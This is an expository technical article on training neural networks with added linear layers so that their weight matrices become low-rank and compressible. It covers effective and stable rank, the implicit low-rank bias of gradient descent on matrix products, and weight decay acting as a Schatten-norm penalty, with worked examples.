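# Training with added linear layers to obtain low-rank, compressible neural networks

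## Background: low-rank matrices and what an added linear layer changes

Training with added linear layers, also called linear over-parameterization, is a way to make a neural network easier to compress. During training, a product of several matrices, with no activation function between them, replaces each weight matrix. After training, the product multiplies out to a single matrix. This matrix tends to have low rank, so two much thinner matrices can replace it with little loss of accuracy. The extra matrices change which function the network learns, but not which functions it can compute.

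### Layers, singular values and rank

The simplest kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron, is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and applies an activation function φ to every entry of the result, so it outputs φ(Wx). (Most layers also add a constant vector, the bias, which makes no difference here.) A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zeros. Training adjusts the weight matrices by gradient descent. Each step computes how the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, changes with each matrix entry, and shifts that entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

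Without activation functions, the whole chain of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix, the product of the layers' weight matrices. Theorists still study these deep linear networks because they are tractable and show some of the same behaviour as networks with activation functions. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the theory of low-rank structure is still almost entirely limited to deep linear networks.

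Any m by n matrix W has a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. U and Vᵀ are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and Σ is zero except for the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal. W turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. A 512 by 512 matrix of rank 64 maps a 512-dimensional input onto a 64-dimensional subspace and loses the input's components in the other 448 dimensions.

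Truncation keeps the r largest singular values of W, with their directions, and sets the others to zero. No other matrix of rank r or less is closer to W. To see why, let B be any matrix of rank r or less. B sends a subspace of dimension at least n − r to zero, and the first r + 1 input directions of W span a subspace of dimension r + 1. These dimensions add up to more than n, so the two subspaces share a vector v of length one. Bv is zero, but Wv has length at least σᵣ₊₁. So B differs from W by at least σᵣ₊₁ on v, while the truncated matrix differs from W by at most σᵣ₊₁ on every input of length one.

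The same matrix is also closest when distance is the sum of squared differences between entries, and the error is then the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Balzano and colleagues trace this result to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936; Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that rotations leave unchanged. If the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped, there is more than one closest matrix.

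"Closest" here refers to distance between the weights. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, points out that plain truncation does not minimise the error in the layer's outputs on real inputs, which is the error that matters in use. A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the inputs are large along it.

### Effective rank and stable rank

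Rank is a poor measure of how compressible a trained weight matrix is. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) stress in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change a matrix's rank. A trained matrix also usually has many singular values that are small but not exactly zero, so it has full rank even if it is very compressible. Two continuous measures are commonly used instead.

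Roy and Vetterli defined the effective rank of a matrix in *The Effective Rank* (2007). Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives fractions pᵢ that add up to one. The effective rank is exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of these fractions, with natural logarithms. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant does not change it.

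Some papers leave out the exponential and call H itself the effective rank. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this "for convenience". Both definitions put matrices in the same order, but their values are not comparable. For a 512 by 512 matrix, the maximum is 512 with the exponential and about 6.2 without it. An entropy of 2 corresponds to an effective rank of about 7.4 under the original definition.

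Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It also lies between 1 and the rank, but squaring makes it far more sensitive to a single dominant direction. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which has full rank but a stable rank below 4/3 at any size. The effective rank of the same matrix approaches 4 as the matrix grows.

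One of Roy and Vetterli's examples, a 4 by 4 matrix with an adjustable correlation between its rows, illustrates all the measures. At a correlation of 0.5, the singular values are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The rank is 4, the effective rank is about 3.08 (the entropy before exponentiating is 1.12), and the stable rank is about 1.23. The stable rank never exceeds the effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) notes.

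Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, favour effective rank as the predictor of how far a matrix can be truncated. They trained LLaMA-type language models with a penalty on the singular values. Truncating the matrices to their effective rank preserved the models' quality, while truncating further sharply reduced it. Stable rank did not predict this threshold, because it can be near 1 while many directions are still active.

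Xu's results point partly the other way. Across the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families of language models, stable rank multiplied by the fraction of parameters kept was a good predictor of lost accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89 for attention layers. But that result came from a method that rescales each matrix by the typical size of its inputs before truncating. For plain truncation, the best formula for accuracy overall had a correlation of only 0.28 and used neither measure. The two studies also address different questions, namely where to cut a given matrix and which models lose more accuracy when cut. For choosing where to cut, effective rank looks like the better guide, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

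### What a low-rank matrix costs to store

Storing a full m by n matrix takes mn numbers. Its rank-r truncation can be stored as two thin matrices, UᵣΣᵣ (m by r) and Vᵣᵀ (r by n), which together take r(m + n) numbers. This saves space only when r is below mn/(m + n), which is half the width for a square matrix. *LRCC* (2026) derives the same threshold for arithmetic, since a full layer takes about 2mn operations per input vector and the two thin ones take about 2r(m + n). Whether fewer operations also take less time depends on the hardware.

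For a layer of 512 by 512 the sums are these:

| Form of the layer | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Original matrix | 262,144 |
| Three square factors, during training | 786,432 |
| Two thin matrices, rank 300 | 307,200 |
| Two thin matrices, rank 256 | 262,144 |
| Two thin matrices, rank 64 | 65,536 |

This layer therefore triples in size for training and can then shrink to a quarter of its original size if rank 64 is enough. A modest drop in rank does not make the layer smaller, since at rank 300 the low-rank version is larger than the original.

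Even the thin form is slightly redundant. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) gives the dimension of the set of matrices of rank at most r as r(m + n − r), which here is 61,440. The thin form has 4,096 (64 squared) more numbers than that, because inserting any invertible 64 by 64 matrix and its inverse between the two thin matrices doesn't change their product.

### The same functions, reached by a different path

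Suppose we replace W during training with a product W_N···W₂W₁ of N matrices. We call each of these matrices a factor and their product the end-to-end matrix, which is the matrix the layer applies. Ordinary training is the case N = 1.

Trager and colleagues state that the product of a chain of linear layers can equal any m by n matrix whose rank is at most the smallest width in the chain, counting the input and output widths, and no others. If no inner width is below min(m, n), the product can therefore equal any m by n matrix W. For example, when the inner widths all equal n, one factor can be W and the rest identity matrices. In a 512 by 512 layer, inner widths of 512 or more leave the set of possible functions unchanged, whereas a single inner width of 64 would cap the rank at 64 throughout training.

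Matrix multiplication is associative, so applying W₁, then W₂, then W₃ to a vector gives the same result as applying W₃W₂W₁ once. The factors can therefore be multiplied into one matrix after training, with the layer's activation function still applied after the product. With a ReLU between the factors, the network would be deeper and represent a different set of functions, and no single matrix could replace the factors.

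But gradient descent behaves differently on factors. The simplest case is a single weight w written as a product ab. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to w, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Ordinary training changes w by −ηg. Training on the factors changes a by −ηbg and b by −ηag, so their product changes by about −η(a² + b²)g. When a and b are both 0.1, w is 0.01 and the step is 0.02 times the ordinary one. When both are 1, the step is twice the ordinary one. Although the loss is still the same function of w, training on the factors moves small weights more slowly than ordinary training does and large weights faster.

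In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) analyzed how added linear layers change training, first for a vector multiplied by one extra scalar and then for products of matrices. In the vector case, when the steps are small and the weights start near zero, the extra scalar has the same effect as combining a learning rate that adapts over time with momentum, a term that carries earlier steps forward. They also proved that the gradient of a fixed penalty added to the loss cannot produce this effect.

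Large networks have more weights than their data can determine, so many different solutions fit equally well, and the solution training reaches depends on the path it takes. If only one matrix fitted the data, changing that path would affect little besides the speed of training. Huh and colleagues trained networks of one to sixteen layers on a regression task until all had zero training error. The deeper ones reached solutions of lower effective rank, measured on the similarities between the network's internal responses to different inputs. Networks with four or eight layers did better on held-out data than both shallower and deeper ones, so lower effective rank was not always better.

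### Weight decay and the norms

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each training step, which under plain gradient descent is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights. For a single matrix, this sum is the squared Frobenius norm, which also equals the sum of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The Schatten-p penalty generalises both by raising each singular value to the power p before summing. It equals the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2 and the nuclear norm at p = 1, and it is close to the rank when p is near zero.

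Two small matrices illustrate the difference. One has singular values 1 and 1, and the other has 1.41 and 0. Their squared Frobenius norms are both 2, their nuclear norms are 2 and 1.41, and their Schatten-p penalties with p = 1/2 are 2 and 1.19. Only the last two measures favour the matrix of lower rank. Andriianov and colleagues describe the difference in terms of the update. Ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, while a nuclear-norm penalty subtracts the same amount from each, so the smallest reach zero first. Weight decay on a single matrix therefore doesn't directly favour low rank, but weight decay on the factors of a product does, because it acts on the end-to-end matrix much as a nuclear-norm or Schatten-p penalty would.

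### The procedure

*Structure-Preserving Network Compression Via Low-Rank Induced Training Through Linear Layers Composition* (Alkhouri, Zhang and Wang, 2024) presents the method as a short algorithm called LoRITa. The version below lists rebuilding the layer as a separate step.

1. Expand. Replace each chosen m by n weight matrix with N factors, one of them m by n and the others n by n, and put no activation function between them. (A convolutional layer's weights need reshaping into a matrix first.)
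2. Train all the factors together from random starting values, with weight decay. There is no need to choose a rank yet.
3. Multiply out the factors of each layer. The network now has its original shape and size, and computes exactly what it computed at the end of training.
4. Truncate. Compute the singular value decomposition of each end-to-end matrix and keep the r largest singular values, where r may differ from layer to layer.
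5. Rebuild the layer as two thin linear layers, the first taking the n inputs down to r numbers and the second taking those up to m outputs, followed by the original activation function.

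## Why gradient descent on multiplied matrices tends toward low rank

Weight decay on the factors pushes their product toward low rank, but part of this tendency exists without weight decay. When gradient descent trains a product of matrices, the product's singular values change faster the larger they are, so large ones grow quickly while small ones barely move. The product then has a few large singular values and many tiny ones, for a while and sometimes permanently. The theory behind this assumes no weight decay, very small steps, and factors that start out small and matched to one another. The last two assumptions often fail in practice.

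### The update of the end-to-end matrix

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix W, so that ordinary training changes W by −ηG. The gradient with respect to each factor W_j is AᵀGBᵀ, where A is the product of the factors applied after W_j and B is the product of those applied before it. (Where there are none, A or B is the identity matrix.) A step on W_j alone therefore changes W = AW_jB by −ηAAᵀGBᵀB. When all N factors are updated at once and η is small, these changes add up.

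That sum depends on the individual factors and not only on W. In 2018, Arora and colleagues removed the dependence by assuming that the factors are balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every neighbouring pair. Balanced factors all have the same non-zero singular values, and the output directions of each factor match the input directions of the next. A singular value σ of W is then a product of N equal numbers, σ^(1/N) from each factor. AAᵀ becomes a power of WWᵀ, BᵀB becomes a power of WᵀW, and the update is

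W ← W − η Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((N−j)/N) · G · (WᵀW)^((j−1)/N), with j running from 1 to N.

Raising WWᵀ to a fractional power keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues, the squared singular values of W, to that power. When N = 1, both powers are the identity and the update reduces to ordinary gradient descent. The widths of the factors do not appear in the formula.

If the factors start balanced, gradient descent with small steps keeps them balanced. In the scalar case w = ab, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, a small step with learning rate η changes both a² and b² by about −2ηabg, so a² − b² stays nearly constant. The same cancellation holds for matrices in the limit of infinitesimal steps, known as gradient flow.

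### The singular-value equation

Let u and v be the output and input directions that belong to a singular value σ of W. To see how σ moves, multiply the update by uᵀ on the left and by v on the right. The left-hand power contributes σ^(2(N−j)/N) and the right-hand one σ^(2(j−1)/N). These exponents add up to 2 − 2/N whatever j is, so the sum consists of N equal terms:

dσ/dt = −N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · uᵀGv.

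Arora, Hu and colleagues derived this equation in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). The quantity −uᵀGv is the pull of the data on σ, and it would be σ's entire rate of change under ordinary training with a single matrix. Training a product of N matrices multiplies it by 2σ when N = 2 and by 3σ^(4/3) when N = 3. The multiplier for a singular value of 1 is therefore 100 times the multiplier for 0.01 at N = 2, and 464 times at N = 3. This ratio approaches 10,000 as N grows, because the exponent of σ approaches 2. The exponent is 0, 1, 4/3, 3/2 and so on for N = 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so adding a second matrix changes it more than adding any later one.

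Dividing by σ gives the relative growth rate, which is the pull times N · σ^(1 − 2/N). At N = 2, this rate does not depend on σ, so two singular values under the same pull keep their ratio. When N is 3 or more, the larger singular value has a higher relative growth rate, so their ratio increases even if the pull from the data is the same for both.

The directions u and v also change. Arora, Hu and colleagues proved that u and v stop changing only when they align with the singular vectors of the gradient. In their matrix-completion experiments, u and v did align with these vectors for as long as the matrix was still changing.

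The same multiplier can make training faster, since it enlarges the updates to singular values that are already large. In 2018, Arora and colleagues found that training on a regression task sped up markedly when the loss was the fourth power of the error, but slowed slightly when it was the squared error. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) recommends adding linear layers as a practical way to speed up the training of networks with activation functions.

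### A worked example

Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between W and a fully known target matrix with singular values 1 and 0.2. If the directions of W already match those of the target, the pull on each singular value is its target s minus its current value, and the equation becomes

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · (s − σ).

Both singular values start at 0.001. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The last two columns describe the moment when the larger singular value reaches 0.99.

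| Number of factors | Larger value at half its target | Smaller value at half its target | Smaller value at that moment | Effective rank at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.198 | 1.569 |
| N = 2 | 3.45 | 13.2 | 0.0095 | 1.055 |
| N = 3 | 9.14 | 42.6 | 0.0021 | 1.015 |

Under ordinary training, the two singular values reach their targets together. With two factors, the smaller one has covered 5% of the distance to its target when the larger has nearly reached its own, and with three factors it has covered about 1%. When training with factors, each singular value stays near its starting size, rises abruptly and then levels off. Researchers call this pattern incremental learning because the values rise one after another, from largest to smallest.

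For N = 2 the curve has a closed form, which *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) uses as a warm-up: σ(t) = σ₀s / (σ₀ + (s − σ₀)e^(−2st)), where σ₀ is the starting value. As σ₀ shrinks, the jump comes at about log(1/σ₀)/(2s), so a singular value whose target is one fifth as large takes about five times as long to jump. Making σ₀ ten times smaller delays the two jumps in the table by 1.15 and 5.8 at N = 2, and by about 11.5 and 58 at N = 3. More factors thus separate the singular values more cleanly, but the jumps come much later.

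### Why slow growth does not always mean low rank

If training continues, the matrices in all three rows of the table reach the target, the only matrix with zero loss, so their effective rank is 1.57 in every case. Getting a rank-one matrix would require stopping training between the first and second jumps.

The other possibility is that the data do not determine the matrix. Take a 2 by 2 matrix and a single measurement, the top left entry plus half the bottom right entry, which should equal 1. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this. Let the factors be equal multiples of the identity, so that both singular values again start at 0.001 and the matrix stays diagonal. The equation then gives these end points:

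| Number of factors | Final singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 1.89 |
| N = 2 | 0.984 and 0.031 | 1.15 |
| N = 3 | 0.997 and 0.006 | 1.04 |

Every row fits the measurement exactly, without early stopping. The loss gradient with respect to the second singular value is half as large as that for the first, and both gradients vanish once the first value has grown enough to fit the measurement. At N = 1, the second value still grows half as much as the first, but with multiple factors it barely grows at all. Arora, Hu and colleagues solved this single-measurement case in general. They found that the second singular value grows linearly with the first at N = 1 and as a power of it at N = 2. For N ≥ 3, it levels off however large the first becomes.

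Layers in large networks resemble the second example more than the first, because many solutions fit their data. Directions in which the data produce no gradient keep their small initial size, which is also why training can sometimes stay inside a small fixed subspace. But if the task requires a high-rank matrix and the data are plentiful, adding factors will only delay the high-rank solution.

### Does training minimise a norm or the rank?

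In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that when many matrices fit the data, gradient descent on two full-width factors converges to the one with the smallest nuclear norm, provided the steps are small enough and the start is close enough to zero. In one of their experiments, gradient descent recovered a symmetric 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries and nothing in the set-up limited its rank. With 25 measurements, recovery was impossible, but the solutions still had a low nuclear norm.

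Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of W, and the weights form a matrix. The proof covers the special case in which these weight matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Symmetric matrices that commute share the same directions, so the directions of W stay fixed and only its singular values change, as in the examples above. Matrix completion, where each measurement is one entry of an unknown matrix, usually falls outside this case.

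Arora and colleagues questioned the conjecture in 2019 on two grounds, the first of them theoretical. The proof for the commuting case extends unchanged to any number of factors, and it yields the nuclear norm each time. Since deeper factorisations favour low rank more strongly, one might have expected N factors to minimise a Schatten-p penalty with p falling as N rises. Arora and colleagues also constructed commuting cases in which the solution is not even a local minimum of that penalty for any p below 1, so the most natural family of norms cannot describe the effect of depth.

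The second ground came from experiments in which they completed random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from varying numbers of observed entries. With many entries, every method found the true matrix, which also has the smallest nuclear norm, so these cases do not show which explanation is right. With few entries, gradient descent on factors found matrices with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. These differences were larger with three factors than with two, and three factors also recovered the matrix more accurately. Four factors behaved like three. Training seems to reduce rank rather than nuclear norm when the two conflict.

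In 2020, according to Li and colleagues' summary, Razin and Cohen exhibited a class of completion problems in which the rank falls during training while every norm grows toward infinity. A 2 by 2 matrix illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the data fix both off-diagonal entries at 1 and the bottom right entry at 0, leaving the top left entry x free. The determinant is then −1, so the two singular values always multiply to 1. At x = 0 they are both 1, which gives the smallest possible nuclear norm and the largest possible effective rank. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the nuclear norm is larger and the effective rank is lower.

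Gradient flow on factors can push x upward without limit. By the singular-value equation, a singular value cannot reach zero in finite time when N is 2 or more, so the determinant of W cannot change sign. If the determinant starts positive, W can never fit the data exactly, because an exact fit has determinant −1. The loss can still approach zero, but only if the bottom right entry shrinks toward zero from above while x grows fast enough to keep the determinant positive. The matrix therefore approaches rank one as its norm diverges. No rule that picks the fitting matrix with the smallest norm can produce this behavior.

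Li and colleagues explain the tendency toward low rank with a procedure, greedy low-rank learning, instead of a norm. The procedure starts at the zero matrix and runs gradient descent with the rank limited to one until it converges. If another direction could still lower the loss, it adds a tiny component along the direction in which the loss falls fastest, raises the rank limit by one, and runs gradient descent again. They argue that gradient flow on two factors follows the same path in the limit as the starting values approach zero. Near each stopping point, the remaining tiny singular values grow exponentially, at rates set by how steeply the loss falls along their directions. If the starting values are small enough, the fastest-growing one becomes large while the others are still negligible. They also give a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

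This account is the most convincing. Its predictions match those of nuclear norm minimization in simple cases and differ from them where the experimental results do, and it explains the steps in the training curves. However, the analysis covers only symmetric matrices and requires a single fastest direction at each stage. For three or more factors, the proof covers only the early part of training. A greedy search may also stop at a rank above the lowest possible one.

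Li and colleagues also find that extra depth makes the result less sensitive to the starting size. In the single-measurement example, the second singular value ends at 0.006 when three factors start at 0.001, but two factors must start at about 0.00004 to reach the same value. Arora, Hu and colleagues found in their completion runs that smaller starts lowered the rank at N = 2 but had no visible effect at N = 3.

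### The rival account: more room for low-rank maps

Huh and colleagues conjecture that as depth increases, a larger share of all possible parameter settings gives low effective rank, so almost any search, not just gradient descent, is more likely to end at such a setting. They suggest that this probably complements the theory of gradient descent.

Their first evidence comes from untrained networks. For each of five depths from 1 to 16, they drew 4,096 random sets of weights, with all layers 32 wide, and passed 256 random inputs through each network. They computed the effective rank of the responses, as in their regression experiment. The distribution shifted toward lower values with every increase in depth, with little overlap between depths. Normal and uniform weights gave the same pattern, with and without ReLUs. In the linear case, a product of random square matrices still has full rank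 with probability one, but its effective rank falls because its singular values spread further apart with each multiplication.

A theorem supports the sampling by showing that, for linear networks with weights drawn from one normal distribution, adding a layer never increases the effective rank of the product in the limit of infinite width. It applies to random matrices before training and does not predict the result of training.

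They then trained linear networks of one to eight layers with six optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum, Adam, the second-order method L-BFGS, the evolutionary method CMA-ES, and random search. Deeper networks ended at lower effective rank under all six. Random search drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best, and it was the only method that did not reach zero training loss. Its result is weaker evidence than it appears, because its candidates came from the same kind of distribution that the sampling had shown to favour low rank. The CMA-ES result is stronger evidence because that method uses no gradients and did fit the data.

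Deep networks start at low rank, but that does not fully explain why they end there. Huh and colleagues gave shallower linear networks the starting distribution of a 32-layer one and trained them by gradient descent on a regression task of rank 24. The shallower networks still ended at higher effective rank than the deeper ones. This result does not favour the volume explanation over gradient dynamics, because the multiplier N · σ^(2 − 2/N) predicts the same outcome. The deepest networks also failed to reach zero training error, despite an extensive search over training settings, so some of their low rank reflects a failure to fit a task that required higher rank.

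The singular-value equation cannot explain the low-rank bias found with random sampling or gradient-free search, and volume alone does not predict that singular values jump one at a time in order of size. When added linear layers are trained in the usual way, both effects favor low rank.

### Small steps and balanced starts

The singular-value equation describes real training runs well when its conditions hold. In 2018, Arora and colleagues compared gradient descent on two and three factors, initialized near zero, with their formula for the end-to-end update. On a regression task with 2,565 examples and one output, the training curves nearly coincided.

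Ordinary starting values, however, are neither small nor balanced. A 512 by 512 factor with independent random entries of variance 1/512 has a largest singular value close to 2, and two such factors drawn independently do not match. This mismatch can eliminate the slow phase. When a weight of 0.001 is written as a product ab, the multiplier a² + b² is 0.002 if a and b are equal, but about 1, the same as in ordinary training, if a is 1 and b is 0.001. Under gradient flow without weight decay, the mismatch never shrinks and becomes less important only if the weights grow large compared with it.

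Starting the factors very close to zero slows training, because the multiplier is then tiny for every singular value. In the 2018 experiments, a network of four factors started near zero made visible progress only after about 65,000 steps, and a network of eight had made none after 100,000. Starting each factor at the identity matrix fixed this. Identity factors are exactly balanced, but they set every singular value of W to 1, where the multiplier is the same for all. This is a bad starting point for compression, because singular values in directions the data do not affect would stay at 1 instead of near zero.

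Huh and colleagues found that a small image classifier departed from the theory. The effective rank of its weights fell and later rose again, with or without added linear layers. They suspect that the theory's assumptions of balance and infinitesimal steps do not hold in such networks.

Wang and Chou (2026) examined finite steps and noisy targets in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*. They used symmetric targets, started all factors at the same small multiple of the identity, and defined effective rank differently, as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. In a 20 by 20 example with two factors and leading eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, a learning rate of 0.005 produced three clear plateaus, where W was close to the best approximations of rank one, two and three. All three plateaus vanished at a learning rate of 0.1.

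They proved that the low-rank phase still occurs when noise is added to the target, provided the noise is small enough. During that phase, the effective rank differs from its noiseless value in proportion to the noise. In their simulations, more noise made training leave the rank-two plateau earlier. These results are reassuring about imperfect data, but they still rely on the assumption of matched starts. Every plateau is also still temporary, because the data fully determine the target.

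### Depth in classification

Most of this theory uses squared error, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. This loss keeps falling as the network's outputs for the correct classes grow, and it never reaches zero. The singular values therefore have no target value at which to stop growing, so the theory has to describe the form W takes as it grows.

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) study this tendency in a simplified classifier where the features fed to the last layers can take any value, which makes it equivalent to a deep linear network. With two factors and K classes, training leads to neural collapse, in which the class outputs spread out at the widest possible angles and W has K − 1 equal singular values. Neural collapse is no longer the global optimum with three factors and at least six classes, or with four or more factors and at least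 four classes.

Gradient descent tends toward low rank because a low-rank product of matrices can produce larger outputs from weights of the same size. If N matrices each have Frobenius norm 1 and r equal singular values, and their singular directions match, their product has Frobenius norm r^(−(N−1)/2). With ten classes and five factors, this norm is 0.012 for neural collapse, which has rank 9, and 0.25 for a rank-2 solution. The rank-2 solution separates the classes by smaller angles, but its outputs are twenty times larger, which lowers the loss. In the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement within a restricted class of solutions has rank 2 and places the classes evenly around a circle.

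Garrod and colleagues also follow the singular values during training, from a special start that keeps the directions fixed, and obtain the same exponent, 2 − 2/N. Early in training, all the singular values are pulled almost equally, so whether they separate depends on their relative growth rates. With two factors, larger singular values have no advantage and the values drift toward equality, while with three or more, the larger ones grow proportionally faster. Separation in this classifier therefore needs at least three factors, although two were enough when the singular values had different targets.

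Greater width weakens depth's tendency to lower the rank. When wide factors start from random values, the early updates increase all K − 1 singular values at nearly the same speed, and the final effective rank is higher. This is consistent with the 2018 formula, which does not contain the widths, because that formula takes the current W as given and width changes the initial W.

The pattern also appeared in image classifiers for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, where Garrod and colleagues put a stack of fully connected ReLU layers on top of a standard convolutional network. Deeper stacks produced outputs of lower effective rank, more clearly on MNIST, while wider stacks generally produced outputs of higher effective rank. Across 45 MNIST models, lower effective rank tended to go with worse accuracy on new images. Because the stacks contained activation functions, these results are only indirect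 evidence about added linear layers.

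## Why weight decay on the factors penalises rank

Without weight decay, training a product of matrices only delays the growth of small singular values, which still appear eventually if fitting the data requires them. Weight decay on the factors also changes the final solution. With N factors, it amounts to a Schatten-p penalty on the end-to-end matrix with p = 2/N, which can permanently remove directions that the data only weakly support. This equivalence is a theorem about the minima of the training loss, and it holds for any loss function. Less is firmly established about whether training reaches the right minimum, especially for networks with activation functions.

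### Two factors give the nuclear norm

In the simplest case, a single weight w is written as a product ab, and weight decay with coefficient λ adds (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss. Because (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, ½(a² + b²) is at least |ab|, with equality when a and b have the same magnitude. For example, the penalty for w = 0.04 is 0.04λ when it is split as 0.2 × 0.2, but 0.085λ when it is split as 0.4 × 0.1. Training can change the split without changing w, so the smallest penalty for a given w is λ|w|. Decay on w itself would add (λ/2)w², whose slope shrinks as w approaches zero. The slope of λ|w| has magnitude λ for any nonzero w, so a data-loss gradient with magnitude below λ cannot keep w away from zero.

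For matrices, the claim is that the smallest value of ½(‖W₂‖² + ‖W₁‖²), over all ways to write W as W₂W₁, is the nuclear norm of W. Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the output and input directions of the singular value σᵢ. Then

σᵢ = uᵢᵀW₂W₁vᵢ ≤ |W₂ᵀuᵢ| · |W₁vᵢ| ≤ ½(|W₂ᵀuᵢ|² + |W₁vᵢ|²).

The first inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and the second is the scalar inequality from above. We then sum over i. The uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, so the sum of the |W₂ᵀuᵢ|² is at most ‖W₂‖², and likewise the sum of the |W₁vᵢ|² is at most ‖W₁‖². The nuclear norm is therefore at most ½(‖W₂‖² + ‖W₁‖²) for every factorisation.

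The factors reach this bound when W₂ has columns √σᵢ·uᵢ and W₁ has rows √σᵢ·vᵢᵀ. Their product is then W, and the squared norm of each is the sum of the σᵢ. The inner width must be at least the rank of W, and any extra columns of W₂ and rows of W₁ can be zero.

The inequalities become equalities exactly when W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, which is the balance condition from the theory of training without decay. So for any loss L, the lowest value of L(W₂W₁) + (λ/2)(‖W₂‖² + ‖W₁‖²) equals the lowest value of L(W) + λ‖W‖∗, where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm of W. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald credit this equivalence to Srebro and Shraibman (2005) in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024).

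### More factors give a Schatten penalty

If a weight w is a product of N numbers, the average of their squares is at least |w|^(2/N), because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean. The matrix version is

minimum of Σⱼ‖Wⱼ‖² over all W_N···W₁ = W, which equals N · Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/N).

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) states this theorem for inner widths of at least min(m, n). The proof also uses the fact that, for any p > 0, replacing each singular value of a matrix product with the product of the factors' singular values, matched in order of size, cannot decrease the sum of the p-th powers. Setting p = 2/N and applying the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to each term gives the bound, and balanced factors reach it.

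With one matrix, the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, and with two it is twice the nuclear norm. Three matrices give a Schatten exponent of p = 2/3, and four give p = 1/2. As the number of matrices N grows, σ^(2/N) approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value σ, so the penalty divided by N approaches the rank.

Alkhouri and colleagues prove a more general identity, in which each factor j has its own Schatten exponent pⱼ and 1/p is the sum of the 1/pⱼ. Weight decay sets every pⱼ to 2, which again gives 1/p = N/2. A later passage of their paper pairs K factors with p = 1/K, but the identity gives p = 2/K. For two factors, this is p = 1, the nuclear norm, rather than p = 1/2. The error overstates the strength of the penalty but does not affect the algorithm, which only applies ordinary weight decay.

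### A worked example

Let the loss be ½‖W − D‖² plus λ/2 times the summed squared norms of the factors, where D is diagonal with entries 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At the global minimum, W has the same singular directions as D, so each singular value σ can be found separately from its target d. It minimises ½(σ − d)² + (λN/2)σ^(2/N). Setting the derivative to zero gives

d − σ = λσ^(2/N − 1).

The right-hand side is the amount that decay takes off the target. It is λσ for a single matrix, exactly λ for two factors, and λ/σ^(1/3) for three. For λ = 0.1 the global minima are these:

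| Target | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With a single matrix, weight decay only rescales D to D/1.1, and the rank stays at 5 for every λ. With two factors, it subtracts 0.1 from each singular value, which is too little to reduce any of them to zero. With three factors the smallest value becomes zero, and with four the two smallest do, although the largest value is almost the same in every column.

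With three factors, the optimal singular value is zero for any target below 2λ^(3/4), which is 0.356 here. A target just above that cut-off shrinks to half its size, about 0.18. The solution therefore has no singular values between 0 and 0.18, which makes it easier to decide where to truncate. Two factors leave no such gap. For example, a target of 0.11 would shrink to 0.01.

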